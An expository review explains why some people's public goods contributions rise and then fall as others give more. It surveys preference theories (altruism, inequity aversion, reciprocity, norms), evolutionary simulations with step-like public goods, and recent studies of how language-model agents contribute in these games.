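An altruist who cares about the size of the project can have a falling schedule. Suppose they want it to hold 40 tokens and no more. They give everything until the others average 6, then cut back by about three tokens for each one-token rise in that average, and stop at 14. This schedule has the falling part of a hump but not the rising part. Economists call the cutback crowding out. Fehr and Schmidt point out that simple altruism implies each tax-funded dollar a government puts into a public good displaces a dollar of private giving, whereas measured displacement is small.

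Altruism can produce conditional cooperation if the altruist's concern for others weakens as they get richer. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why Social Preferences Matter*, argue that it cannot, because altruists are kind unconditionally, but this holds only if their concern is constant. When the other three players each give one more token, the altruist gains 1.2 and each of them gains only 0.2, so they fall further behind and the altruist has more reason to give. Suppose the altruist values everyone's earnings on a logarithmic scale, where a token matters less the more someone already has, and gives each of the others half the weight they give themselves. They then do best by matching the others' contributions exactly, which equalises everyone's earnings. Such an altruist can look like a perfect conditional cooperator, but they keep matching all the way to 20 tokens, so their contributions don't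 form a hump.

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's own model, from 1999, is one of the most common explanations of conditional cooperation. People in this model dislike earning less than others, with a strength α, and dislike earning more than others, with a strength β. In a group of four, a person's utility is

own earnings − (α/3) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) − (β/3) × (sum of the amounts by which the person is ahead).

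When the others all give x and the person gives less, the person is ahead of each of them by x − g. The formula becomes

20 + 1.2x − 0.6g − β(x − g).

Each further token costs 0.6 and removes β of guilt at being ahead. Someone whose β is above 0.6 therefore gives x and stops there, because another token would cost 0.6 and also put them behind. Someone whose β is below 0.6 gives nothing.

This comparison does not depend on x, so no fixed β produces a rise followed by a fall. A person whose β is exactly 0.6 is indifferent between all contributions from 0 to x, and so could choose a hump-shaped schedule but would have no reason to. Even if β dropped below 0.6 halfway down the table, the contribution would fall from 10 to zero in one step.

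Two related theories don't produce a hump. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels assume that people compare their own share of the total with an equal share. A person who gives x already has an equal share, so nobody gives more than x, and how much less they give depends on how much they care about equality. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin combine concern for the worst-off member with concern for total earnings. In this game, people with those concerns give nothing, match exactly or give everything, depending on the weights.

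The table shows only the others' average, which may hide differences between them. An average of 10 could mean contributions of 5, 10 and 15. A person with a β above 0.6 who suspects this will give only 5, since a sixth token would bring their earnings closer to those of two members but below those of the third. An average of 20 is possible only if all the others give 20, so the same person gives 20 in the last row, and their schedule sags in the middle, where a hump-shaped one peaks.

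The model is linear partly for convenience. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that linearity forces people into all-or-nothing choices in some games, and that a curved version would avoid this. If guilt grows faster as the payoff gap widens, people tolerate a fixed gap. For example, if guilt is 0.05 times the square of the gap, a person gives nothing until the others' average contribution, x, reaches 6, and gives x − 6 after that.

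Curving guilt the other way does produce a hump. Suppose a person feels one token's worth of guilt for every token they are ahead, up to a maximum of 6. If the others contribute x on average, matching them costs 0.6x, which is less than the guilt it avoids until x reaches 10. From 11 on, it is cheaper to give nothing and accept the guilt. Giving part of the amount doesn't help much. When the others average 15, contributing 10 costs 6 tokens and leaves 5 tokens' worth of guilt, while contributing nothing leaves only 6 tokens' worth of guilt.

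This person matches others' contributions up to 10 and then drops straight to zero. The six Zurich students' average contribution fell gradually, but several people with different limits could have produced that average. Capped guilt is an illustration, not part of Fehr and Schmidt's model.

Inequity aversion may not explain even the rising limb. In games where even a selfish person should contribute something, Fallucchi and colleagues found that people would match others' contributions exactly only with extreme values, such as an α of 4 and a β of 2. Fehr and Schmidt rule out a β above 1, which would make someone throw away their own money just to be less far ahead. No values of α and β could explain why the typical strong conditional cooperator switched from contributing the most profitable amount to matching others.

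### Reciprocity

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from three observations: people make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and they do both more readily when the sacrifice is smaller. In his two-player model, how kind the other player is to you depends on how much they let you earn compared with the midpoint between the most and the least they could have let you earn. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger later extended the theory to larger groups.

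A simplified version for the linear game leaves out what the others expected in return. Each of them could have given anything from 0 to 20 tokens, so giving 10 is neutral, giving less is unkind and giving more is kind. Suppose the person filling in the table values each token the others earn at 0.1 × (x − 10), where x is the others' average contribution. Giving is worthwhile once this value exceeds 0.5, so the person gives nothing when the average is 15 or less and all 20 tokens when it is higher. Half the endowment matters here too, but as the point above which the person starts to place a positive value on the others' earnings.

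Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher instead measure kindness mainly by comparing what the players earn. Cartwright and Lovett (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and the Marginal per Capita Return in Public Good Games*, apply their theory to a person who knows that the others each gave x. With an MPCR of m in a group of n, the contribution is

x − (1 − m) / (ρ × m × (n − 1)), or zero if that is negative,

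where ρ is the strength of the person's wish to reciprocate. In the standard game the amount subtracted is 0.5/ρ. Someone with a ρ of 0.1 gives nothing until the others average 5, and then always gives 5 less than they do.

In both theories, the value of giving depends on how kind the others have been, and a larger contribution always counts as at least as kind as a smaller one. The cost of giving stays at 0.6, so giving can never become less attractive further down the table. In David Levine's similar theory, people respond to what sort of person they are dealing with, so if high contributions show that the others are altruistic, the giver cares more about them.

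For a hump to appear, a very large contribution would have to seem less kind than a moderate one. A suspicious person might think that someone who gives 20 is trying to coax money out of the others. This suspicion makes little sense in the standard game. Cartwright and Lovett calculate that a selfish player who sees an even chance that the last mover will match their contribution gains from contributing only if the MPCR is above 0.86. If one player contributes first and the other three respond, the threshold falls to 0.4, so suspicion should produce more humps in that version. Cartwright and Lovett ran both versions and found that the order of moves made little difference to behavior, although they compared conditional cooperation in general rather than humps in particular.

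A more promising explanation is guilt at letting people down, which Charness and Dufwenberg have modelled. People who feel this guilt strongly enough give what they think others expect of them. They might believe that someone who gives 10 is counting on everyone else to do the same, while someone who gives 20 would give it anyway and expects nothing in return. Their schedule would then rise and fall with those expectations. Experimenters could test this by asking participants what they think the others expect in each row.

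In their Prague experiment, Katuščák and Miklánek found that humps were about as common when participants responded to numbers from outsiders, to whom they owed nothing, as when they responded to numbers from their own group. This gives little support to explanations based on reciprocity of any kind.

### Norms and the idea that half is enough

People can follow a norm about how much to give without caring about anyone's earnings or intentions. In 1984 the economist Robert Sugden proposed that people feel obliged to give as much as others do, up to the amount they would like everyone to give. In the linear game the group earns most when everyone gives 20, so someone who understands this should match others' contributions all the way up to 20.

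Ernst Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger proposed in 2018 that people feel worse when they fall short of a norm. To apply this idea, Fallucchi and colleagues treat the others' average, x, as the norm and subtract ρ × (x − g)² from the earnings of anyone whose contribution, g, is below x. This ρ measures the strength of the norm. Each token given costs 0.6, so the person stops 0.3/ρ tokens below the norm, or 5 tokens below it when ρ is 0.06. The reciprocal person with a ρ of 0.1 has the same schedule, so researchers can't tell the two apart from the standard table.

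With a ρ just above 0.6, people who can give only whole tokens match exactly. Fallucchi and colleagues prefer this explanation for strong conditional cooperators because it also accounts for their behavior in the other three games. It works less well for weak conditional cooperators, whose choices across the four games fit best with a ρ between 0.015 and 0.03. Even a ρ of 0.03 implies that they give nothing in the linear game until the others average more than 10.

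A norm that giving half the endowment is enough would produce a plateau rather than a hump, even though the typical turning point is near half. Suppose people feel obliged to match what others give, but only up to 10 tokens, half the endowment. They would still feel obliged to give 10 when the others give 15 or 20, so their contribution schedule would rise to 10 and stay there. Sugden's theory leads to the same plateau for someone who would like everyone to give 10.

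An obligation to contribute produces the falling part of the hump only if the group owes it collectively. For example, a subject might think that the four members together owe the project 40 tokens, half of their combined endowment. This subject would have the same contribution schedule as a conditional cooperator who mistakenly believes that tokens above 40 are wasted, so only questions about the payoffs could distinguish the norm from the misunderstanding.

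Some people do seem drawn to giving half. In the East Anglia study, 15.5% of participants had schedules that were closest to giving 10 in every row, compared with 3–7% in three earlier samples. But the people in this group gave about half even when the others gave nothing.

People's moral judgments could show whether they hold a norm that requires less of them once a partner's contribution is high enough. In *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, Gavassa Pérez (2022) had participants rate the morality of one player's contribution for all 16 combinations in a two-player game, where each player had 30 tokens and could give 0, 10, 20 or 30. Gavassa Pérez then tested whether people avoid contributions they themselves consider blameworthy. Such avoidance would produce a hump if someone thought it wrong to give nothing when the partner gives 10 or 20, but acceptable when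 the partner gives 30.

Gavassa Pérez also used separate games to measure each participant's selfishness, inequality aversion, reciprocity, spite, and concern for the total and for the worst-off player. When the MPCR was 0.6, blame avoidance, inequality aversion and concern for the worst-off player best explained people's schedules, while reciprocity did not help explain them. These results are more favorable to inequality aversion than the East Anglia results, but the tests differ because in Gavassa Pérez's game a selfish person's best contribution was always either nothing or everything. Of the three best explanations, only blame avoidance can accommodate a hump without changing the theory, because the ratings can take any shape.

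### Giving until the others have enough

People might also stop because the others are doing well enough. As an illustration, and not a published explanation, take a member who matches the others but is content once each of them earns 26 tokens. That happens when

20 + 0.2x + 0.4g = 26, or g = 15 − 0.5x.

The member gives the smaller of x, the others' average contribution, and 15 − 0.5x. When x is 10 or less, the others earn at most 26 if the member matches them, so the member does. When the others give 15 each, they would earn 23 without the member's help, and 7.5 tokens from the member bring them up to 26. When they give 20, they would earn 24, and 5 tokens are enough. The member's contribution therefore peaks at 10 and falls to 5. The fall is slow because each of the others gains only 0.2 when they all give one more token.

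This rule puts the peak in the same place as the group norm and capped guilt, but the three respond differently to the MPCR. A higher MPCR brings the others to 26 sooner, so the turning point comes earlier. It also makes matching cheaper, so someone with capped guilt keeps matching longer. The MPCR makes no difference to someone who thinks the project should be half full.

| Rule | Gives when others average 15 | Gives when others average 20 | Turning point, MPCR 0.3 | MPCR 0.4 | MPCR 0.5 | MPCR 0.8 |
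|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others need 26 each | 7.5 | 5 | None | 10 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Guilt never exceeds 6 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 10 | 12 | None |
| Project should be half full | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Changing the endowment is a less decisive test, because a goal for the others' earnings can give the same turning point as the group norm. If everyone starts with 30 tokens, the norm moves the turning point to 15. Someone who wants the others to earn 26 gives nothing, because they already have more than that. Someone who wants them to gain 6 tokens still turns at 10, but someone who wants them to gain 30% also turns at 15. A more direct test would be to pay each of the other three members a bonus of 6 tokens. A member who only wants the others to have 26 would then stop giving, but the bonus wouldn't affect someone who follows a norm about contributions.

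Cartwright and Lovett collected full schedules at MPCRs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Conditional cooperation was less common at 0.2 but still the most frequent pattern, even though a contributed token then returns only 0.8 to the whole group. Unconditional contributions changed much more. A test of how the MPCR affects the hump would have to compare where individual schedules peak, because the overall share of hump-shaped schedules could mislead. For example, at an MPCR of 0.8, someone who wants the others to have 26 gives at most about 2 tokens and could be mistaken for a free rider.

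Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) had the same people fill in contribution schedules for several games in groups of four. The total return to the group was the same in each game, but the members' individual returns varied. This design could separate two of the rules, because a person's own return determines how much money they lose by contributing, while the others' returns determine how soon the others have enough.

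The Prague experiment, with 10 tokens and an MPCR of 0.75, provides a rougher check. If the limits in the table shrink in proportion to the endowment, the group norm predicts a turning point at 5 and the earnings target predicts one at 1.5. Capped guilt predicts no hump, because matching costs so little, yet humps were about as common there as usual. This is only weak evidence against capped guilt as a general explanation, because humps were just as common with meaningless numbers.

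## Evolutionary models in which the hump survives

Theories of preference describe what hump-shaped contributors might want, but don't explain why they would come to want it. Evolutionary models simulate players with fixed contribution schedules over many generations. Schedules that earn more spread through offspring or imitation, and a few players in each generation switch schedules at random. A schedule lasts if it earns at least as much as its rivals, whatever motive or mistake produces it.

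### Models that leave the hump out or select against it

*Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) models players on a grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups of five. Some are free riders, whom evolutionary modellers usually call defectors. Each of the other types contributes a fixed amount if at least a certain number of the other four group members are not free riders. That number is zero for unconditional cooperators and four for the most cautious type.

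With only unconditional cooperators and free riders on the grid, cooperation died out unless the project multiplied contributions by more than about 3.75. When the most cautious cooperators were also present, free riders disappeared even with a multiplier barely above 1. Cautious cooperators contribute nothing to any group that contains a free rider, so free riders at the edge of a cluster of cautious cooperators gain nothing, while groups inside the cluster contribute in full. The clusters grow until they surround the free riders, leaving them in pockets that shrink.

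This result doesn't show how a hump-shaped strategy would fare, because nobody in the model gives less when more neighbours are willing to give. Such a strategy would also need an upper limit, for example contributing only if two or three of the other four are willing.

*Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) includes hump-shaped schedules. Each schedule specifies what a player contributes when the others contribute, on average, none, half or all of their endowment. Each of these three contributions can be none, half or all of the player's own endowment, with straight lines between them, which makes 27 schedules. Five of these rise and then fall, including the tent schedule. The simulation had 20 groups of 20 players in a linear game, and groups sometimes fought. A group that contributed over 10 percentage points more than its rival always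 won, and its members' descendants replaced the losing group.

Contributions fell from half of the endowment to under 10% within 20 generations, then climbed to about 80%. By then about 90% of the players followed the same schedule, giving nothing until the others averaged half of the endowment and then rising to full contribution. These players lose little to free riders, and a group of them can contribute everything. Perfect conditional cooperators remained a small minority, because a few indiscriminate givers can draw them into contributing while free riders profit. Tent players have the same weakness, and a group of them never gives more than half of its endowment, so it loses every fight against a group that gives everything.

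The starting conditions also disadvantaged the tent schedule. Players began by expecting everyone else to contribute fully, and a tent player responds to that by giving nothing. If tent players then expect the others to repeat their last contributions, a group made up only of tent players never contributes anything.

### Ambiguous reciprocity between pairs

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found that a class of schedules they call ambiguous reciprocity can destroy cooperation. In their model, 40 groups of 24 players split into random pairs, and each pair plays 100 times. The first player transfers any part of an endowment, the second responds, and every transfer doubles in value. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer.

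Escalating players give more than they just received, where possible, and de-escalating players give less. Ambiguous reciprocators give more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one, and their transfer never falls as the partner's rises. For example, a player might give 0.3 of the endowment plus 0.4 times the partner's transfer. This player gives 0.3 when the partner gives nothing and 0.7 when the partner gives everything, and two such players end up giving 0.5 each.

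Cooperation often spread and lasted when the only possible rules were escalation, de-escalation and exact matching. It still spread when ambiguous rules were also possible, but it never lasted. Once everyone opens generously, players have little room to escalate, so how strongly they would escalate hardly affects their earnings. The strength of escalation then drifts at random until ambiguous reciprocators can start to spread. De-escalating players then replace them, and cooperation collapses. Playing 1,000 times instead of 100 made almost no difference.

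The tent schedule is not a form of ambiguous reciprocity, because its response falls when the partner gives more than half. Tent players also match low transfers instead of responding with more, so they do nothing to revive cooperation. Both strategies give back less than they receive from a generous partner, but the tent schedule goes much further, giving nothing in response to a full transfer. Otsubo and colleagues cite Efferson and colleagues' result as evidence that hump-like strategies destabilise cooperation in pairs. The analogy is reasonable, but the result is about rules whose response rises throughout.

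In many of Efferson and colleagues' simulations, cooperation lasted when repeated play was combined with competition between groups. Neither reliably sustained cooperation alone. Cooperators in Zhang and Perc's model also needed group conflict. The project or transfer is linear in both models.

### Goods that come in steps

Many public goods are not linear. The 2020 article *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* gives the example of predators that need to surround their prey. One hunter can determine whether everybody eats, but extra hunters add nothing once there are enough to surround the prey.

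Giving less to generous partners can then be the profitable response. *Why humans might help strangers*, a 2015 review, describes the snowdrift game, in which two drivers meet at a blocked road. Each wants the other to clear it, but would rather clear it alone than not get home. Each driver therefore does best by staying in the car if the other shovels and shoveling if the other stays in the car.

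The shape of the production function also changes which fixed contributions can last. Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, found that players evolve to give nothing in a linear game. With a sharp threshold, giving exactly the threshold amount is stable only until players who give nothing appear. With a smooth S-shaped function, contributions above half can be robustly stable under some conditions. These players don't respond to one another, so the analysis does not cover schedules.

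### Four strategies in 112 environments

Otsubo and colleagues combined conditional schedules with step-like goods. Each of their simulated players is a free rider, an unconditional cooperator who gives everything, a perfect conditional cooperator or a hump-shaped contributor who follows exactly the tent schedule. If the endowment is 1, a player's earnings are

1 + 0.4 × N × S − own contribution,

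where N is the group size and S is the share of its full value that the project delivers. S depends on the group's average contribution and on a steepness parameter, K. When K is 1, the function is nearly linear, and raising the average from 40% to 60% of the endowment raises S by about the same amount. When K is 16, the same change raises S from 17% to 83%. At 128, the highest value, the project delivers almost nothing below an average of half and almost everything above it.

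The simulation tested every group size from 3 to 16 at eight levels of steepness, with 20 runs for each of the 112 combinations. A run had 250 groups and lasted 50,000 generations, starting with nothing but free riders who expected nothing from others. In each generation:

1. Players form random groups and make a first contribution based on an inherited belief about the others.
2. They respond to the others' average contribution in the previous round until contributions settle, and the settled contributions determine their earnings.
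3. The next generation comes from the whole population in proportion to earnings, regardless of group. Each player inherits a strategy and a slightly altered belief, and has a 1% chance of getting a random strategy instead.

Groups never fight in this model, so a strategy benefits from helping its group only if its own players earn more than average.

At a steepness of 16, the outcome depended strongly on group size.

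| Group size | Strategies in the final generations | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conditional cooperators about 96% | High |
| 12 | Hump-shaped contributors 56%, unconditional cooperators 23% | 56% |
| 16 | Free riders 49%, hump-shaped contributors 26%, conditional cooperators 22%, unconditional cooperators 2% | 5% |

Conditional cooperators do well in small groups partly because they seldom meet a free rider there. If 5% of the population are free riders, 81% of groups of four contain none, compared with 44% of groups of 16. Hump-shaped contributors were the most common type in groups of about 7 to 13 when the steepness was at least 8. Unconditional cooperators were never the most common type, but they made up 10–25% of the population wherever hump-shaped contributors were the most common.

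Otsubo and colleagues then repeated the simulation without the hump. At a steepness of 16, free riders took over in groups of nine or more, whereas groups of up to 13 kept cooperating when the hump was available, and average earnings were much higher. The hump still helped, but less, when the project was almost linear. In the smallest groups, where conditional cooperators could sustain cooperation alone, adding the hump slightly reduced cooperation.

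### Why one unconditional cooperator is enough

Players who exploit generosity keep generous players in the population, which seems odd. The reason is easiest to see when the project is a perfect step, meaning that it delivers its full value if the group's average contribution is above half and nothing otherwise.

Take a group of N with h tent players, in which everyone else gives 1. If each tent player gives c, the other members' average contribution, as a tent player sees it, is

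x = [(N − h) + (h − 1) × c] / (N − 1).

With at least one unconditional cooperator present, tent players can't settle on the rising part of their schedule, because by matching the average they follow the cooperator upwards until it passes half. They settle on the falling part, where each gives 1 − x. Solving c = 1 − x gives

c = (h − 1) / (N − 2 + h).

In a group of 12 with one unconditional cooperator, h is 11 and each tent player gives 10/21, or 0.476. The group's average is 0.52, just above the threshold. If the 11 tent players start by giving nothing, they give 0.09, 0.17 and 0.25 in the next three rounds, reach 0.49 in the seventh, and then oscillate around 0.476 by smaller and smaller amounts.

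A group of only tent players never passes the threshold. If they all first expect an average contribution of 0.56, each gives 0.44 and keeps giving that amount. The table gives the settled contributions and earnings in a group of 12, where the project is worth 4.8 to each member if it succeeds.

| Unconditional cooperators | Each tent player gives | Group average | Tent player earns | Unconditional cooperator earns |
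|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 | – |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 5.32 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 5.35 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 5.49 | 4.80 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.92 | 5.80 | 4.80 |

Tent players always earn more than the unconditional cooperators in their group. But someone who joins 11 tent players earns 4.80 by giving everything and only 0.56 as another tent player. Unconditional cooperators therefore spread when they are rare, because they are often the one member who makes the project succeed. When they are common, most groups would succeed without any particular one of them, and tent players spread instead. With the numbers in the table, the two types earn the same on average when about 82% of the population are tent players. About one group in ten then has no unconditional cooperator and fails, and these failures keep unconditional cooperators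 from dying out.

Unconditional cooperators coexist less easily with free riders than with tent players. A lone cooperator among free riders achieves nothing, because the project needs about half of the group. Otsubo and colleagues calculate that, with an MPCR of 0.4, unconditional cooperators and free riders can coexist only in groups of 11 or more, and even then a population of free riders remains stable. Tent players and unconditional cooperators can coexist in any group of three or more.

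The formula can also be extended to show what keeps free riders out. A free rider lowers tent players' contributions as strongly as an unconditional cooperator raises them. In a group with one of each, the ten tent players settle at exactly half, and the average doesn't pass the threshold. The project fully succeeds only if unconditional cooperators outnumber free riders. Because tent players exploit unconditional cooperators and so keep them scarce, a free rider often lands in a group with too few of them for the project to fully succeed. In the 82% mix, a rare free rider would earn between 3.9 and 4.6, depending on whether an average of exactly half delivers none or half of the value, while everyone else earns 4.8.

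A rare conditional cooperator also does slightly worse than the tent players. With one unconditional cooperator and ten tent players, the conditional cooperator gives 0.52 to match the average, while a tent player in its place would give 0.476 and receive the same benefit.

### Changing the assumptions

The turning point has to be at least as high as the threshold. If the project succeeds only when a group of 12 averages more than 0.6, but the tent players still turn at 0.5, one unconditional cooperator raises the average only to 0.52, and success takes five. A lone cooperator can no longer make the project succeed, so cooperators can't spread from small numbers. Otsubo and colleagues found that a hump that turns too early does badly and can damage cooperation, but they leave open whether real people adjust their turning point to the good in question.

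The margin is also thin. If the 11 tent players each give 10% less than their schedule prescribes, the group's average falls to 0.496 and the perfect step produces no benefit. A steep but smooth function is less sensitive to such shortfalls. At a steepness of 16, the same average still produces almost half of the full value, which is enough to reward the unconditional cooperator.

The model's four fixed strategies leave out an obvious rival, a player who matches others up to half the endowment and then stays at half. This plateau player would respond to a single unconditional cooperator much as a tent player does, and would also help carry the group past the threshold. In the 82% mix, tent players would save only about 5% of an endowment per game compared with plateau players, or roughly 1% of their earnings. A difference that small can decide an outcome over 50,000 generations, but it means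 the model explains why people match up to half better than it explains why they give less beyond that point. Otsubo and colleagues acknowledge that real schedules often differ from the ideal types and that the results may not hold for a continuous range of strategies.

The simulation and the analysis also give different results for large groups. In the analysis, hump-shaped contributors and unconditional cooperators can coexist stably across most of the range of group sizes and steepness, but in the simulation cooperation collapsed in groups of 16. Unlike the analysis, the simulation starts from free riders, adds random mutants and lets initial beliefs evolve. The mutants may partly explain the collapse, because a large group is more likely to contain a free rider that cancels out its only unconditional cooperator.

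### From simulated groups to people

When groups of four play a linear public goods game, conditional cooperators prevail in the simulation, as they do in the laboratory, but the model does not explain the minority of hump-shaped contributors. At a steepness of 16, none of the three outcomes resembles the laboratory mix of types.

People might instead learn the hump elsewhere and bring it to the experiment. Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm (2022), in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, consider the idea that people learn to cooperate in situations with nonlinear benefits, where cooperating can benefit them, and then do the same in any game that looks similar. A hump learned in groups with step-like benefits would then be a sensible rule for those groups that people misapply in linear games.

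A habit of this kind might show up more often in larger groups. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, had 66 students in Arizona fill in contribution tables for groups of two, four and eight, with an MPCR of 0.7. Three student coders sorted the graphs by eye. Nine students had a hump in groups of two, nine in groups of four and 13 in groups of eight, including all nine who had one in groups of four. The increase is in the direction expected from the model, but a change in four people could easily be due to chance, and the game was linear throughout.

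Evolution may not be needed to explain why people give less when others give more. In the East Anglia game, the most profitable contribution fell as the others gave more. Fallucchi and colleagues found that participants who gave little or nothing in the linear game typically gave almost exactly the most profitable amount in this one, without any feedback. If people can adapt to the payoffs this quickly, they could work out for themselves to give less as others give more to a step-like good.

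Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, provide data on a threshold good. In the simplest version of their game, two players have 24 tokens each per round, and both receive 20 more if they contribute at least 24 between them. A player needs to add only 8 if the partner gives 16, and 4 if the partner gives 20. Giving more can therefore lead a partner to give less.

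In this game, self-interest explains the falling side of the hump but not the gradual rise. In a single round, a selfish player does best by giving nothing if the partner gives fewer than 4 tokens, 19 if the partner gives 5, and one less for each further token the partner gives. A tent schedule scaled to 24 tokens is identical to this from 12 tokens on. Below 12, a player following the tent schedule matches the partner's contribution and would do better giving nothing, because the two contributions miss the threshold and are wasted.

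In the experiment, 550 participants played linear games and 554 played threshold games, in pairs and for at least 20 rounds. Some pairs had unequal endowments or unequally productive contributions. Players' contributions rose strongly with their partner's earlier contributions in every version of the linear game, but the relationship was weak or negative in the threshold games. In every threshold version, the most common outcome was for both players to give half of their endowment, even when the pair would have spent less if the more productive player had given most of the total.

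These results support the evolutionary argument's claim that people respond differently to step-like goods. They don't show that individual players' contributions rise and then fall, because a negative relationship across many pairs could come from players who give less whenever their partner gives more. Pairs are also much smaller than the groups of 7 to 13 in which the simulated hump did best. When endowments were unequal, pairs reached the threshold less often, especially in the early rounds, when many pairs gave too much or too little in total. The players in Otsubo and colleagues' model all have the same endowment and start giving less at exactly the level the project requires, which real groups may find much harder to arrange.

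## What tests of language-model agents have found

Researchers now have large language models play the same games as people, by describing the game in a prompt and treating the model's reply as its move. Most of these experiments measure how much the agents give, but few measure how their giving changes across the full range of what others might give, which is needed to detect a hump. None of the studies described here reports how many of a current frontier model's contribution schedules are hump-shaped.

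### Schedules from language models

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) came closest to such a count in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, while preparing an experiment with people. To find out what advice a participant might get from an AI system, they posed as participants in the standard game and asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast 100 times each what to do.

For the contribution table, ChatGPT recommended free riding 86% of the time. Gemini recommended free riding 43% of the time and exact matching 54% of the time. At most 14% of ChatGPT's schedules and 3% of Gemini's could therefore have been hump-shaped, and Atella-Suri and Kube do not describe these remaining schedules.

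Each of these percentages comes from one model answering the same question 100 times, whereas the Zurich percentages describe a population. Gemini gave two very different schedules across its answers, so it was not one type of player. The percentages also reflect what the models advise, which may differ from how they would play. Both models are fast consumer models from the spring of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

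Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the strategy method on three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download. The prompt described the standard game and asked the agent to suppose that each of the other three members contributed a given number of tokens. Teo asked for the agent's contribution 20 times at each of 11 numbers, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. Teo reports the slope of a straight line through the answers, with its standard error in brackets. Size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words.

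| Temperature | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.17) | 0.55 (0.15) |
| 0.5 | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.34 (0.18) | 0.70 (0.07) |
| 0.7 | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.27 (0.17) | 0.57 (0.09) |
| 1.0 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.16) | 0.49 (0.08) |
| 1.3 | 0.14 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.17) | 0.47 (0.08) |

Larger models responded more strongly to what others gave. Teo places the largest one in a human range of 0.5 to 0.7 and attributes that range to the 2001 Zurich paper, but the paper gives no such figure. A better comparison is the later Zurich experiment, in which the participants' average schedule, free riders included, rose by 0.425 tokens for each token the others gave. The largest model was at least that responsive at every temperature.

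Teo publishes only slopes, which can hide a hump, but the standard errors give some evidence of the schedule's shape. For a line fitted to 220 separate answers between 0 and 20, the slope's ordinary standard error could not exceed about 0.11. The 7-billion-parameter model's standard errors are 0.16 to 0.18, so Teo probably fitted the line to the 11 average answers. If so, those averages were typically about 3.5 tokens away from the line, and the schedule was far from straight.

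A hump-shaped pattern could produce these numbers. On this grid, an agent that matches the others up to 12 tokens, and then gives one token less for each further token they give, has a slope of 0.27 and a standard error of 0.16. Teo reports almost exactly these values for the 7-billion model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. But an agent that gives nothing when the others give nothing, and 12 tokens otherwise, has the same slope and standard error. Determining which pattern is closer to the model's behaviour would require the 11 averages themselves.

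Teo's version of the task also differs from the Zurich one. The prompt describes ten rounds with the same partners, so the agent could contribute to encourage future cooperation rather than to respond to generosity. The agent also saw one number at a time instead of a whole table, so a hump could not come from it favoring the middle row.

### Groups made of copies

Teo also had the models play the game for ten rounds in groups of four copies of the same model with the same settings. The experiment covered 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, training and wording. Teo compared the results with data from students in St. Gallen, whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in a few combinations, but more slowly than the students' did.

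Teo concludes that the models have a rule for responding to others but don't revise their expectations as the game goes on. The rising contributions alone don't establish this. If every agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 for each token that the others averaged in the last round, a group that starts at 8 tokens each will climb towards 10, even though its members respond to one another in every round. Under the average Zurich schedule, contributions fall to 1.7 tokens because players give only 0.96 when the others give nothing. Whether contributions rise or fall depends on this baseline as well as on the slope, and Teo doesn't report the baseline.

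A test of the final round supports Teo's conclusion better. When the prompt said the current round was the last, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game but not to whether it was in the last round.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve downloadable models through several classic experiments. Each model was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The public goods game again had four players, 20 tokens and ten rounds. Eleven models completed it, with 30 runs each. The table gives their average contributions as a percentage of the endowment, along with those of a simple program that plays as a conditional cooperator.

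| Player | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Phi3-mini | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Conditional-cooperator program | 48% | 7% |
| People, in earlier studies | 50% | 15% |

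Seven models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less. Eight started out contributing about as much as people do, but none were close to the human level by the end. The conditional-cooperator program's contributions did decline as people's do, so the rules of the game do not prevent the decline.

These paths also rule out a tent schedule for some of the models. If all members of a group follow the tent schedule in response to the previous round, nobody gives more than half, so the group can't climb from 50% to 99%. Qwen3-14B's constant 50% is less informative, because it could come from agents that always give half, match the others exactly, follow the tent schedule, or match the others up to half and give half above that.

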